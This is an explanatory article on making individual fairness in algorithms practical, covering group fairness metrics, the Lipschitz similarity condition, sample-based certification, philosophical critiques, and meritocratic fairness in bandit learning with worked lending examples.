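# Making individual fairness in algorithms practical without strong assumptions

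## What statistical and individual fairness each promise

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how decision rules learned from data treat the people they score. Lenders use such rules to screen applicants, and courts use them to inform bail and parole decisions. A rule can be unfair without anybody intending it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that predicts who will commit another crime. Its training data record arrests rather than crimes, and arrest records probably over-represent minority populations that the police patrol more heavily. Even with clean data, a model that minimizes its average error will fit the majority group best, because that group makes up most of the data.

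Correcting such a rule requires a definition of fairness, and most proposals fall into two families. A statistical definition, often called group fairness, requires some average, such as an error rate, to be about equal across chosen groups. An individual definition sets requirements for particular people or pairs of people rather than for group averages.

Statistical and individual fairness can differ greatly, as an example from *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) shows. An imagined population splits evenly into men and women and evenly into two races, blue and green. A classifier, meaning a rule that sorts people into classes, jails every blue man and every green woman and nobody else. Suppose that 400 people would commit no crime if released, 100 in each combination of race and gender. The table shows how many of them the classifier jails.

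| | Men | Women | Rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Green | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate by gender | 50% | 50% | |

A harmless blue man is certain to go to jail, even though a regulator who compared men with women, and then blue people with green people, would find no disparity. The equal rates guarantee that men as a whole fare no worse than women and that blue people as a whole fare no worse than green people, but they guarantee nothing about his own chances. He would much prefer a court that tossed a fair coin for every defendant, which would produce the same 50 percent in every margin of the table but give him an even chance of avoiding jail.

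*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the error rates match if being a true positive case does not depend on race or gender. That condition is simpler than real life, but the researchers found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. The obvious repair is to add the four combinations to the list of groups. Later methods do this for very large collections of groups, though each guarantee is still an average over a group.

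### Rates, calibration and coin tosses

Most statistical definitions of fairness use one or more of three quantities. One is a group's positive rate, the share of its members whom the classifier labels positive. "Positive" only means the label the classifier is designed to detect, so it can lead to a good outcome, such as a loan, or a bad one, such as jail. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal positive rates across groups.

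The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the classifier labels positive. Here Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction. The table above shows this rate. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive true outcome whom the classifier labels negative. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups.

Calibration applies to scores, not yes-or-no labels. A risk score R is calibrated if, among people who receive the score r, a fraction r turn out to have the outcome: P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r. Calibration by group requires this within each group. A similar measure for yes-or-no labels is the positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct.

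These requirements collide with one another. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, derive the conflict from one formula. If p is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, TPR the share of those people whom the classifier catches, and FPR its false positive rate, then the group's positive predictive value is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

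Suppose that, in each of two groups, a classifier flags 80 percent of the people who have an outcome and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who don't. If half the group has the outcome, 80 percent of the flags are correct, but if only a fifth has it, 50 percent are. When groups differ in how common the outcome is, an imperfect classifier cannot, outside trivial cases, equalize both error rates and the predictive value (the share of flags that are correct), so choosing a statistical definition of fairness also means choosing which disparities to tolerate.

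None of these quantities describes one person. The textbook's chapter *Classification* warns against reading a calibrated score as an individual probability. A score of 0.3 for 100 people is calibrated if 30 of them have the outcome, even if those 30 were certain to have it and the other 70 were never at risk.

Statistical parity also leaves room for abuse. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which launched individual fairness in its modern form, opens its case with examples. A firm can interview minority candidates at the required rate but take little care to find the strong ones, then cite their poor results as a reason not to bother. An advertiser can show an ad to members of a group who are likely to want the product and to outsiders who almost certainly do not. Both groups then see the ad equally often, but the advertiser can tell from a click who belongs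 to the group. A third example involves no ill will. If one community steers its most talented students into engineering and another steers them into finance, an employer who looks for talent among economics graduates will pick the wrong people from the first community, even while selecting from both at the same rate. Barocas and his co-authors add that a company with more data on one group will tend to choose more accurately within it, so it may select carelessly from the other group without intending to.

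A randomized classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome and then draws the outcome at random, so an applicant might have a 70 percent chance of a loan. In statistical fairness, randomization is mainly a convenience, because choosing at random between two classifiers can achieve combinations of error rates that neither achieves alone. In individual fairness, it allows a single person to have a false positive rate. As Kearns and colleagues explain in *Average Individual Fairness*, the rate can be averaged over the classifier's random draws instead of over a population. In the blue and green society, that rate is 100 percent for a harmless blue man and zero for a harmless green man. In the coin-tossing court, it is 50 percent for both.

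### Why statistical definitions are easy to check

Statistical definitions of fairness dominate research and practice largely because they are easy to verify. Each depends only on how a few recorded variables occur together: group, decision and, for most definitions, true outcome. If all three are binary, eight numbers fully describe how they occur together, and an auditor can estimate them from a sample of cases. The auditor doesn't need to know how the classifier works or how features relate to outcomes, or to judge which people are similar. Chouldechova and Roth therefore write that these definitions require no assumptions about the data.

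That claim is mathematically correct but slightly overstates what the records contain. An auditor needs to know each person's group and, to check error rates and calibration, their true outcome. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases him, so a real court would never see the outcomes of the 200 people wrongly jailed in the table.

Small groups cause a separate problem, because a single decision in a group of 20 people changes the positive rate by five percentage points. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that standard audits often flag disparities in small intersectional groups that are essentially noise, while their fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara proposes treating the audit as a statistical test that accounts for group size. More data would also help here,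 but not with the obstacles to individual fairness.

### Two promises to individuals

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Similarity is measured by a metric, a function that gives the distance between two people for the decision at hand. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed that a learning algorithm should never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. They define a person's quality as the true expected result of choosing them, such as their chance of repaying a loan.

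Either promise would protect the blue man. Under the first, if the metric places him very close to a green man with the same record, the classifier cannot jail one for certain and release the other. The second implies that any two people who would commit no crime face the same risk of jail. Neither promise refers to race or gender, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, counts as a practical advantage where privacy rules or missing records leave group membership unknown. The survey adds that a suitable metric is hard to define and depends on context.

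Individual fairness can conflict with statistical fairness, so it is not simply a stricter version of the same requirement. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), describes this conflict. If two groups have different score distributions, equal acceptance rates may require a different threshold for each, and two nearly identical people from different groups can then get different decisions. A single threshold treats those two people alike but leaves the gap in acceptance rates between the groups. A similarity metric based on features shaped by past discrimination can even make that gap look justified.

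### The problem as Chouldechova and Roth stated it

Chouldechova and Roth's October 2018 report, which followed a meeting of about fifty experts that March, compares statistical and individual definitions of fairness. Statistical definitions are simple and verifiable but protect only "average" members of a group. Individual definitions mean more to the person concerned but seem to need significant assumptions. The approach of Dwork and colleagues requires a metric that people agree on, and agreeing on one seems to be a hard fairness problem itself. The approach of Joseph and colleagues seems to require strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relation between a person's features and the outcome. Given these obstacles, Chouldechova and Roth wrote that "it remains unclear whether individual notions of fairness can be made practical".

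They then asked whether one could get some of the "best of both worlds" with constraints that a designer can implement without strong assumptions about the data or special knowledge, and that still guarantee something meaningful to individuals. They saw promise in requiring a statistical definition to hold across a very large number of groups instead of a few, although they noted that this keeps the weaknesses of statistical fairness on a smaller scale. They also described early work that replaced full knowledge of the metric with limited access to it, such as a judge who points out violations. They objected that this work still assumes some metric perfectly defines what is fair, and asked what could be done with feedback from people whose answers may not fit any metric.

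Chouldechova and Roth published a revised version, *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), in a computing magazine. Their verdict on individual fairness had not changed. A new summary box listed, among the field's open questions, how to find definitions that guarantee something to each individual and remain actionable.

Both versions leave out a third family, causal definitions. These depend on what would have happened to a person under different circumstances, for instance whether a lender would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of another race. Chouldechova and Roth say in a footnote that they left them out because a separate workshop was going to cover them.

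The obstacle they described remains. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) say that the difficulty of obtaining the metric has prevented wide adoption of individual fairness, even in fields such as personalized medicine where group averages fit poorly. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also find that individual fairness is underrepresented in real deployments.

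### What counts as practical, and as a strong assumption

A definition of fairness is practical if it passes three tests, and a proposal may pass one and fail another. First, someone must be able to specify the definition, which means writing down everything it refers to for a real decision. Second, an algorithm must be able to compute, in reasonable time, a rule that satisfies the definition and still predicts usefully. A rule that gives everyone the same probability treats similar people similarly, but it is no use to a lender. Third, it must be possible to check that the guarantee holds for new people as well as those in the training data.

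Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show why the second and third tests need separate attention. They set aside the specification problem by assuming the metric is known. Even then, a classifier that treats every similar pair in the training data similarly may not do so in the wider population. They also construct a learning task that has a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate rule. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, any efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair on this task finds only rules about as good as guessing.

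They address this by tolerating violations for a small fraction of randomly drawn pairs of people and allowing slightly more difference in treatment. This version carries over to new people, and they give efficient algorithms for two common types of model. But it can leave some individuals unprotected. If the tolerated fraction is 1 percent of pairs, the guarantee can hold even when 0.5 percent of the population, or 5,000 people in a city of a million, is treated unfairly relative to everybody else.

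A strong assumption is one that a guarantee depends on and that the available data cannot check. Nearly every method, including statistical ones, also relies on the people it scores later being similar to those in the sample. That assumption is ordinary, because later outcomes can contradict it. Attempts to make individual fairness practical tend to rely on at least one of the following assumptions, which are harder to test.

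- An agreed distance between people. No column in a loan file records how alike two applicants ought to count. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organization propose it, and conceded that it would most likely be society's best current approximation.
- A known functional form, for example that the chance of repayment is a weighted sum of an applicant's features. Theorists call the assumption that the truth belongs to the family of functions being learned realizability. Data can expose a bad fit overall, but they cannot show that the form is right for one particular applicant, who either repays or does not.
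- A consistent judge. If people supply the fairness judgements, a method may assume that their answers all follow from a single metric, or at least that the answers do not contradict each other.
- A causal model of how an attribute such as race influences everything else on file. Different models can fit the same records and disagree about what would have happened to a given person.
- Repeated decisions. Kearns and colleagues avoid assumptions about how features relate to outcomes by averaging each person's errors over many decisions, such as the ads an internet user sees or the schools a student applies to. Someone who faces one bail hearing has nothing to average over.

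## Treating similar people similarly when the distance is given

To turn the idea of treating similar people similarly into mathematics, Dwork and colleagues start from a similarity metric that somebody else has already supplied. Write d(x, y) for the distance between two people, where 0 means that they are alike for the decision at hand and 1 means that they could hardly differ more. Write M(x) for the chances that a randomized classifier M gives person x. The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people,

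D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between two sets of chances. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest D is the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 percent.

The condition limits only how much people's chances of each outcome can differ. The decision-maker settles the rest by assigning a loss to each combination of person and outcome. The best fair classifier has the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. Finding it is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns (here, each person's chances) enter only through weighted sums. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently.

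### A lender with three applicants

Suppose a lender expects to gain 0.35 by approving applicant A and 0.05 by approving B, and to lose 0.05 by approving C. A and B are 0.3 apart, B and C are 0.1 apart, and A and C are 0.4 apart.

| | Gain if approved | Chance without the rule | Chance with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.05 | 100% | anywhere from 70% to 100% |
| C | −0.05 | 0% | 10 points below B's |
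| Lender's best total | | 0.40 | 0.355 |

Without the rule, the lender approves A and B, rejects C, and expects to earn 0.40. That breaks the rule, because B and C are only 0.1 apart but their chances of approval differ by 1. Under the rule, the lender still approves A for certain, so B's chance must be at least 70 percent and C's at least 60. Raising B's chance by one point earns as much as raising C's by one point loses, so only the gap between their chances affects the total. The rule caps that gap at 0.1, so the best total is 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.355.

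Several solutions tie for the lender's best total. The lender earns 0.355 by giving B a 70 percent chance and C 60, or by giving B 100 and C 90. It has no reason to prefer either, but B and C both have a better chance under the second. If whoever supplies the metric puts B and C 0.2 apart instead of 0.1, the lender's best total rises only to 0.36, but the permitted gap between their chances doubles.

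Treating everyone identically also satisfies the rule, whatever the distances. Approving all three applicants earns 0.35, nearly as much as the best fair classifier, while rejecting all three earns nothing.

The rule applies to people's chances of getting a loan, so their results can still differ. If B has a 70 percent chance and C has a 60 percent chance, and the lender makes a separate random draw for each, then C gets a loan and B does not in 18 percent of cases. Removing the randomness would not solve this. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proves that when people vary continuously, a procedure without randomness cannot follow the rule unless it gives everyone the same outcome. If it approves some people and rejects others, it must treat two nearly identical people differently. Any sharp cutoff, such as a minimum driving age, has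 this effect.

### Who was to supply the distance

The design grew out of online advertising. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal reported that a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 groups, one of them called "White Picket Fences", and that Capital One used the groups to choose which credit cards to show. Dwork and colleagues did not want fairness to depend on trusting the bank. In their scheme the bank only states its losses, and the network, which holds the data, solves the linear program. A third party, typically a regulator or a civil rights organization, supplies the metric, which they wanted to be public and open to continual refinement. If the network's sorting satisfies the fairness condition, so does any decision the bank bases only on a person's group.

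Dwork and colleagues saw signs that such metrics are within reach in credit scores, in the combinations of grades and test scores that some colleges use, and in AALIM, a cardiology project that finds past patients similar to a new one. None of these quite fits. They themselves remark that a credit score suggests a ranking by quality more than a measure of similarity. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, doubts that a medical system would contain the moral judgements that a fairness metric needs. Dwork and colleagues also considered asking experts about selected pairs of people, an idea that later researchers developed. The choice of metric is still open. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, de Raaij (2026) explains that legal limits and ethical concerns apply to some features, and that for others it is unclear what being close would mean.

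### When the rule equalizes groups, and what it costs

The Lipschitz condition constrains how a classifier treats pairs of people, but it also forces two groups to have nearly equal positive rates when the Earthmover distance between them is small. If each group is a pile of earth spread over a map on which the metric places people, the Earthmover distance is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in positive rates that a classifier satisfying the condition can produce.

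The easy half of the proof pairs each member of one group with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The chances within each pair differ by at most the pair's distance, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance. If every woman in an applicant pool has a male counterpart 0.05 away, approval rates for men and women can differ by at most five percentage points. The other half uses linear programming theory to show that some classifier obeying the rule reaches this limit.

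When groups lie far apart, the rule allows a large gap in their outcomes. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and the metric, which follows credit scores, splits everyone into two tight clusters that are far apart. Out of 1,000 people, the low-credit cluster would hold 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others. If the clusters are almost 1 apart, the Earthmover distance between the groups is close to 0.8. A lender may then offer its better loan only to the high-credit cluster, which includes 90 percent of the majority and 10 percent of the minority.

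That may be fair if credit scores reflect the ability to repay. But a lender hostile to the minority could exploit the same metric by showing the low-credit cluster an advertisement designed to drive customers away. It would lose nine tenths of its minority customers and only a tenth of the others without breaking the rule. Also requiring equal rates doesn't solve the problem neatly, because if the whole minority is in the low-credit cluster, the lender can meet both requirements only by treating everyone alike.

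Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called fair affirmative action. It requires equal rates and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between groups. Each minority member receives a mixture of the treatments that majority members get, chosen to minimize the average distance between minority members and the majority members whose treatments they receive. Alternatively, a regulator could change the metric so that the strongest members of the two groups count as similar to each other, on the view that the original metric does not capture potential that unequal opportunities left undeveloped.

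The decision-maker also loses more under the rule when the metric is more complex. To measure this, Dwork and colleagues suppose each person has an ideal treatment and define the loss as the distance between that person and the person whose treatment they actually get. One simple method gives person x the treatment meant for person y with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so x is more likely to get y's treatment the closer y is.

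How well this works depends on the metric's doubling dimension, the smallest number k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. People arranged along a line have a dimension of about 1, and the dimension rises when people can differ in more independent ways. If people are not packed too tightly, the method's expected loss stays below a limit set by k, but the proven limit grows at least exponentially with k. Some growth is unavoidable, because for every k of 2 or more there are populations with a dimension of order k in which any classifier that obeys the rule has a loss at least proportional to k. These results use a stricter D that compares ratios of chances, so a 2 percent chance counts as double a 1 percent chance rather than almost the same.

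### Why a sample cannot certify the rule

A linear program guarantees fairness only among the people listed in it. A lender also needs a rule for next year's applicants, and listing every possible applicant is rarely feasible. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations, and every pair of combinations adds a constraint.

The lender can learn from a sample instead, but Rothblum and Yona point out that a very small group may be missing from it, and a classifier that discriminates against that group's members will still look perfectly fair on the sample. Their relaxed rule, described earlier as tolerating a small fraction of violations, is

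P(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α,

where x and x′ are two randomly drawn people, h gives each person's chance of a positive outcome, γ is the extra gap allowed and α is the share of pairs that may exceed it. A sample can certify this, because violations that affect more than a small share of pairs will show up. Precision is expensive, though. In their bound, halving the margins of error on both α and γ multiplies the required sample by 16.

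The relaxed rule can leave some individuals unprotected, but it limits how many people can suffer serious unfairness. If α is 1 percent, at most 10 percent of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than 10 percent of the population, and at most 2 percent relative to more than half of it. This holds for every sufficiently large group, including groups that nobody listed in advance.

The value of α needs care because the formula counts all pairs, including those so dissimilar that the rule permits any treatment. If only one pair in 200 is similar enough for the rule to restrict their treatment, an α of 1 percent would allow the rule to be violated for every such pair.

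Rothblum and Yona proved that without this relaxation, an efficient learner may do little better than guess. In a simplified version of their proof, each person is a string of plus and minus ones, and the correct label is the first entry, so the learning problem is trivial without a fairness rule. The proof uses two metrics. Under the first, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so the rule forbids nothing and the perfectly accurate classifier is fair. Under the second, each person has a counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. A fair classifier must treat the two alike, so its error is one half. Cryptography hides the counterparts so well that no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. An efficient algorithm that must never be unfair therefore has to guess under both.

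Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that these metrics are contrived, and exact fairness may be easier to learn with more natural ones. The relaxed rule avoids the difficulty because hidden counterparts make up a vanishing share of all pairs. For the same reason, the perfectly accurate classifier satisfies the relaxed rule even under the second metric, where it treats every person differently from the one person exactly like them.

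The method limits the average size of the violations instead of counting them, which makes it much easier to find a good classifier efficiently. If the average excess is at most 0.001, the difference in treatment can exceed the distance by more than 0.1 for at most 1 percent of pairs. This approach sacrifices some accuracy, since the guarantee compares the result only with classifiers that meet a tighter tolerance.

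### Can similarity define fairness?

Fleisher, a philosopher, accepts that the Lipschitz condition is a useful tool but denies that it defines fairness or that anyone should rely on it alone. One of his objections is that identical treatment always satisfies the condition, even when it is unfair. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies it, and so does a court that raises every defendant's risk score by the same unjustified amount. A defender of the condition could say that these decisions are wrong but not unfair. Fleisher replies that an able applicant the college rejected could rightly call the decision unfair. The better defence is to treat the condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

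Another possible repair is to add the converse rule, that people's chances must differ by at least the distance between them. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, regards this as just as well motivated as the original rule. It would rule out rejecting everyone whenever applicants differ, but it would still allow the uniform increase in risk scores, which leaves every gap unchanged. The two rules also often can't be satisfied together, because they require every gap in chances to equal the distance exactly. In the lending example, chances of 100, 70 and 60 percent do this, but once B and C are 0.2 apart, no three chances can produce gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4.

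Fleisher also argues that the definition is circular. He compares two imaginary universities. One trains a model on past admissions, and the model learns to prefer white applicants, who do succeed more often there because of racism on campus and in the job market. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 points counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can define a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. We can tell them apart only by first judging which uses of race are fair, and the Lipschitz condition does not supply that judgement.

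The best reply is that a metric can still collect such judgements and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, although it gives up the claim to define fairness. Dwork and colleagues left the moral judgements to whoever writes the metric, so it matters that they wanted the metric to be public. A rejected applicant can dispute a published distance much more easily than an unstated preference inside a model.

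Another worry is that the people who supply the judgements have biases they may be unaware of. Averaging many answers removes random errors but not a bias that most of the judges share. As a safeguard, Fleisher suggests also checking group statistics, which can reveal a pattern that no single comparison would.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between two applicants with equal grades and test scores: Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee reasonably remains undecided. If a metric measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student, he argues, the committee's indecision means that Bridget must be exactly as far from the ideal as Claire was both before and after the retake. But the retake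 brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no metric can satisfy all of these conditions.

Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, but this would lose the size of the differences, which the Lipschitz condition needs. A more direct reply is to question whether indecision between two people implies equal distance. A distance limits how differently the college may treat two people, and it need not determine whom to prefer. The college could place Claire slightly closer to the ideal after the retake and still give her and Bridget the same chance. It would then have to defend the numbers as a policy choice rather than a measurement of moral value.

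### Traits that nobody can observe

People may agree on what makes applicants similar but be unable to measure it. A college might want to admit students for their grit, or perseverance towards a goal, but can record only a survey score as a proxy. Friedler and colleagues call the traits that matter the construct space and the recorded proxies the observed space. They think similarity should be defined in the construct space, which nobody can observe.

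If distances in the records are close to the true ones, a classifier that treats people with similar records similarly also treats truly similar people similarly, up to a small error. Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that the distances are close "what you see is what you get". They argue that if measurement distorts one group's traits more than another's, no procedure can guarantee fairness to individuals. They cite research that found verbal questions on the SAT, a college admissions test, worked differently for African American students, which put the validity of those students' scores in doubt.

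The Lipschitz condition is still useful when the measured distances are slightly wrong. If they overstate the true distances by at most 0.1, any two people's chances can differ by at most their true distance plus 0.1. A regulator therefore needs a limit on the error, not a perfect metric. But the regulator can't determine that limit from loan files, so assuming it is known is still a strong assumption.

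Group fairness also depends on an assumption about hidden traits. Friedler and colleagues show that equalizing outcomes across groups guarantees non-discrimination under a different assumption, "we're all equal", which holds that groups hardly differ in the traits that matter. If they do differ, equal outcomes can put the better-performing group at a disadvantage. An auditor can therefore check whether rates are equal without assuming anything about hidden traits, but needs such an assumption to conclude that equal rates are fair.

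### Replacing the distance with base rates

Eva proposes to stop comparing individuals. He considers the suggestion that machine learning could build the metric by finding the features that best predict the outcome. This method would itself be a predictive algorithm whose fairness would need checking. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on without end. Several equally accurate models might also produce quite different metrics, with no principled way to choose among them.

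Groups, by contrast, have a natural measure of similarity for any prediction task in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another default on loans, their average predicted risks should differ by 10 percentage points. A smaller or larger gap would understate or exaggerate the real difference.

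The drawback is that a group's average hides how its individual members are treated. Eva concedes that if an algorithm swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same and base rate tracking does not detect the swap. The Lipschitz condition can detect it, given a suitable metric. Eva replies that this advantage means little while nobody knows how to find such a metric. He adds that swapping many applicants' scores would change the group's error rates and calibration, so a combination of group criteria would detect it.

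That works for large patterns but doesn't protect a single applicant who receives someone else's score, as individual fairness is meant to. In the blue and green society of the previous section, the classifier jails half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes base rate tracking on both if every group's base rate is one half. Base rates can also carry bias, since the criterion will track arrests if the records show arrests rather than crimes.

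Another definition that needs no distance comes from economics. A classifier is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. As de Raaij explains, this definition suits advertising, where people want different things. But when everybody wants a loan, an envy-free classifier has to give everybody the same chance of getting one.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

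Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the lender in the example of the two credit clusters is choosing between beliefs about where group differences come from, rather than between treating similar people similarly and treating groups equally. Suppose a college decides that unjust obstacles lowered the admissions test scores of one group by 100 points. It can adopt a metric that counts a score of 1500 in that group as similar to 1600 in the other, or it can require equal admission rates. Both policies follow from the same belief. If the college instead decides that the difference reflects free choices, it can compare raw scores or require equal calibration, and these policies are also consistent with each other. Conflicts appear when someone combines measures that rest on opposite beliefs, such as raw scores with equal admission rates,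 or adjusted scores with equal calibration.

Binns also argues that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals in any deeper sense. It gives two applicants with the same recorded features the same chances, whatever else is true of them. Someone who wants a decision-maker to consider each case on its own merits will find individual fairness almost as unsatisfactory as group fairness, and may have reason not to use an algorithm at all.

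Binns admits that agreeing on the causes of group differences is difficult both empirically and politically. Even agreement in principle would not remove the mathematical conflict. Once the metric is fixed, the Earthmover distance between the groups determines how much their rates may differ. Adding 100 points to every score in one group can make the two averages equal, but the rule forces nearly equal admission rates only if the whole distribution of adjusted scores is similar in both groups. To guarantee equal rates through the rule, a college would have to keep adjusting the metric until the groups looked alike, which amounts to building the assumption that "we're all equal" into the metric.

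## Never favouring a less qualified applicant

Joseph and colleagues proposed meritocratic fairness, a rule that compares people on merit instead of similarity. A lender may give Ana a higher chance of a loan than Ben only if Ana's expected repayment is higher, so nobody has to judge how alike the two are. But the lender doesn't know either person's expected repayment and has to estimate it from the loans it makes.

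### Learning only from the people chosen

Computer scientists model this situation as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces k machines with unknown average payouts, plays one per round and sees only that machine's payout. In the lending version, one applicant from each of k populations arrives in every round. The lender picks one and learns only whether that person repays. In a contextual bandit problem, the lender also sees each applicant's features before choosing.

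Regret is the total expected reward of the best policy minus that of the learner. It measures what the lender loses by not knowing in advance how much each population repays on average. If population A repays an average of 62 percent of what it borrows and population B repays 50 percent, each loan to B instead of A adds 0.12 to the regret. A learner succeeds if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

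The usual way to keep regret low is to be optimistic. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", computes a range of plausible values for each population's average and picks the population whose range reaches highest. Suppose the lender has made 25 loans to each population and has observed average repayments of 0.62 for A and 0.50 for B. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any outcomes between 0 and 1, gives a 95 percent interval that extends

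√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 25)) ≈ 0.27

either way. A's average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.89, and B's from 0.23 to 0.77. UCB picks A for certain. If B is in fact the better population, which 25 loans can't rule out, the lender has just favoured a less qualified applicant.

Meritocratic fairness forbids this. Write p for an applicant's chance of selection and μ for their true expected reward. An algorithm is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of applicants i and j,

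p(i) > p(j) only if μ(i) > μ(j).

The designer chooses δ, the small probability that the guarantee fails. The rule applies from the first round, so the lender can't treat early applicants unfairly in order to treat later ones better. But it never requires the lender to favour the better applicant. A lender that always chose by lottery would satisfy it, just as treating everyone identically satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

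### Chained confidence intervals

FairBandits, the algorithm Joseph and colleagues designed, gives two populations the same chance while their intervals overlap. The intervals for A and B still overlap after 25 loans each, so the two must have equal chances. If the averages don't change, the simple 95 percent intervals separate only when each extends less than 0.06 either side of its average, which takes about 513 loans to each population.

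A third population makes this harder. Suppose C repays 56 percent on average and the lender has made 600 loans to each population.

| Population | Average repayment | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.565 to 0.675 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.505 to 0.615 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.445 to 0.555 |

The lender can now be confident that A is better than B, but it still has to give them the same chance because C's interval overlaps both of theirs. A and C might be equally good, so they need equal chances. The same is true of C and B, so A and B must have equal chances too. Joseph and colleagues call populations linked in this way "chained". The lender has to make about 2,050 loans to each of the three to break the chain.

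These figures are optimistic because they use simple 95 percent intervals, each of which covers one population at one moment. FairBandits uses wider intervals because its guarantee has to hold for all populations in all rounds. With δ at 5 percent, its intervals extend 0.49 either way after 25 loans to each of two populations, and separating A from B takes about 3,000 loans to each instead of 513.

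In each round, FairBandits picks at random from the populations chained to the one whose interval reaches highest, and permanently drops any population that falls out of the chain. As long as every interval contains its population's true average, a dropped population has a lower average than all those that remain, so the algorithm is fair. But once B is dropped, none of its members will get a loan, even though half of B's borrowers repay.

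### Why learning fairly is slow

Meritocratic fairness would cost the lender nothing if it already knew everyone's expected repayment, because the most profitable policy picks the best applicant and so never favours a worse one. The Lipschitz condition, by contrast, cost even the fully informed lender with three applicants some money. According to *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026), this condition changes the best policy as well as the difficulty of learning it, because a policy can no longer switch abruptly where one option overtakes another.

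Meritocratic fairness reduces performance only because the algorithm has to learn who is more qualified. An algorithm that learns quickly acts on its best guess long before the evidence is conclusive, and a wrong guess favours a less qualified applicant. Joseph and colleagues prove that FairBandits achieves low average regret only after on the order of k³ rounds, where k is the number of populations, whereas ordinary algorithms need on the order of k. Doubling the number of populations therefore multiplies the rounds needed by eight instead of two.

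No fair algorithm can do better in the worst case. The proof arranges the populations in order, with average rewards rising from about one third to two thirds. Each population's average takes one of two neighbouring values, 1/(3k) apart, with equal probability, so any two neighbouring populations have at least a one in four chance of being exactly equal. Until the algorithm can rule out those ties, it must choose all k populations with equal probability. Distinguishing values that close takes on the order of k² observations of a population. Each population is chosen on average only once every k rounds, so the algorithm needs on the order of k³ rounds. In each of those rounds it loses roughly a sixth of a unit of reward, the gap between the best population and the average one.

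When applicants have features, how much fairness slows learning depends on how those features relate to outcomes. Joseph and colleagues show that fair learning is then closely tied to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. For each new case, a KWIK learner must either predict the answer to within a small error or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times.

A lender can use KWIK learners to choose fairly by running one for each population. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender draws at random from all k applicants. Otherwise it chains the predictions together as before and draws from the top chain.

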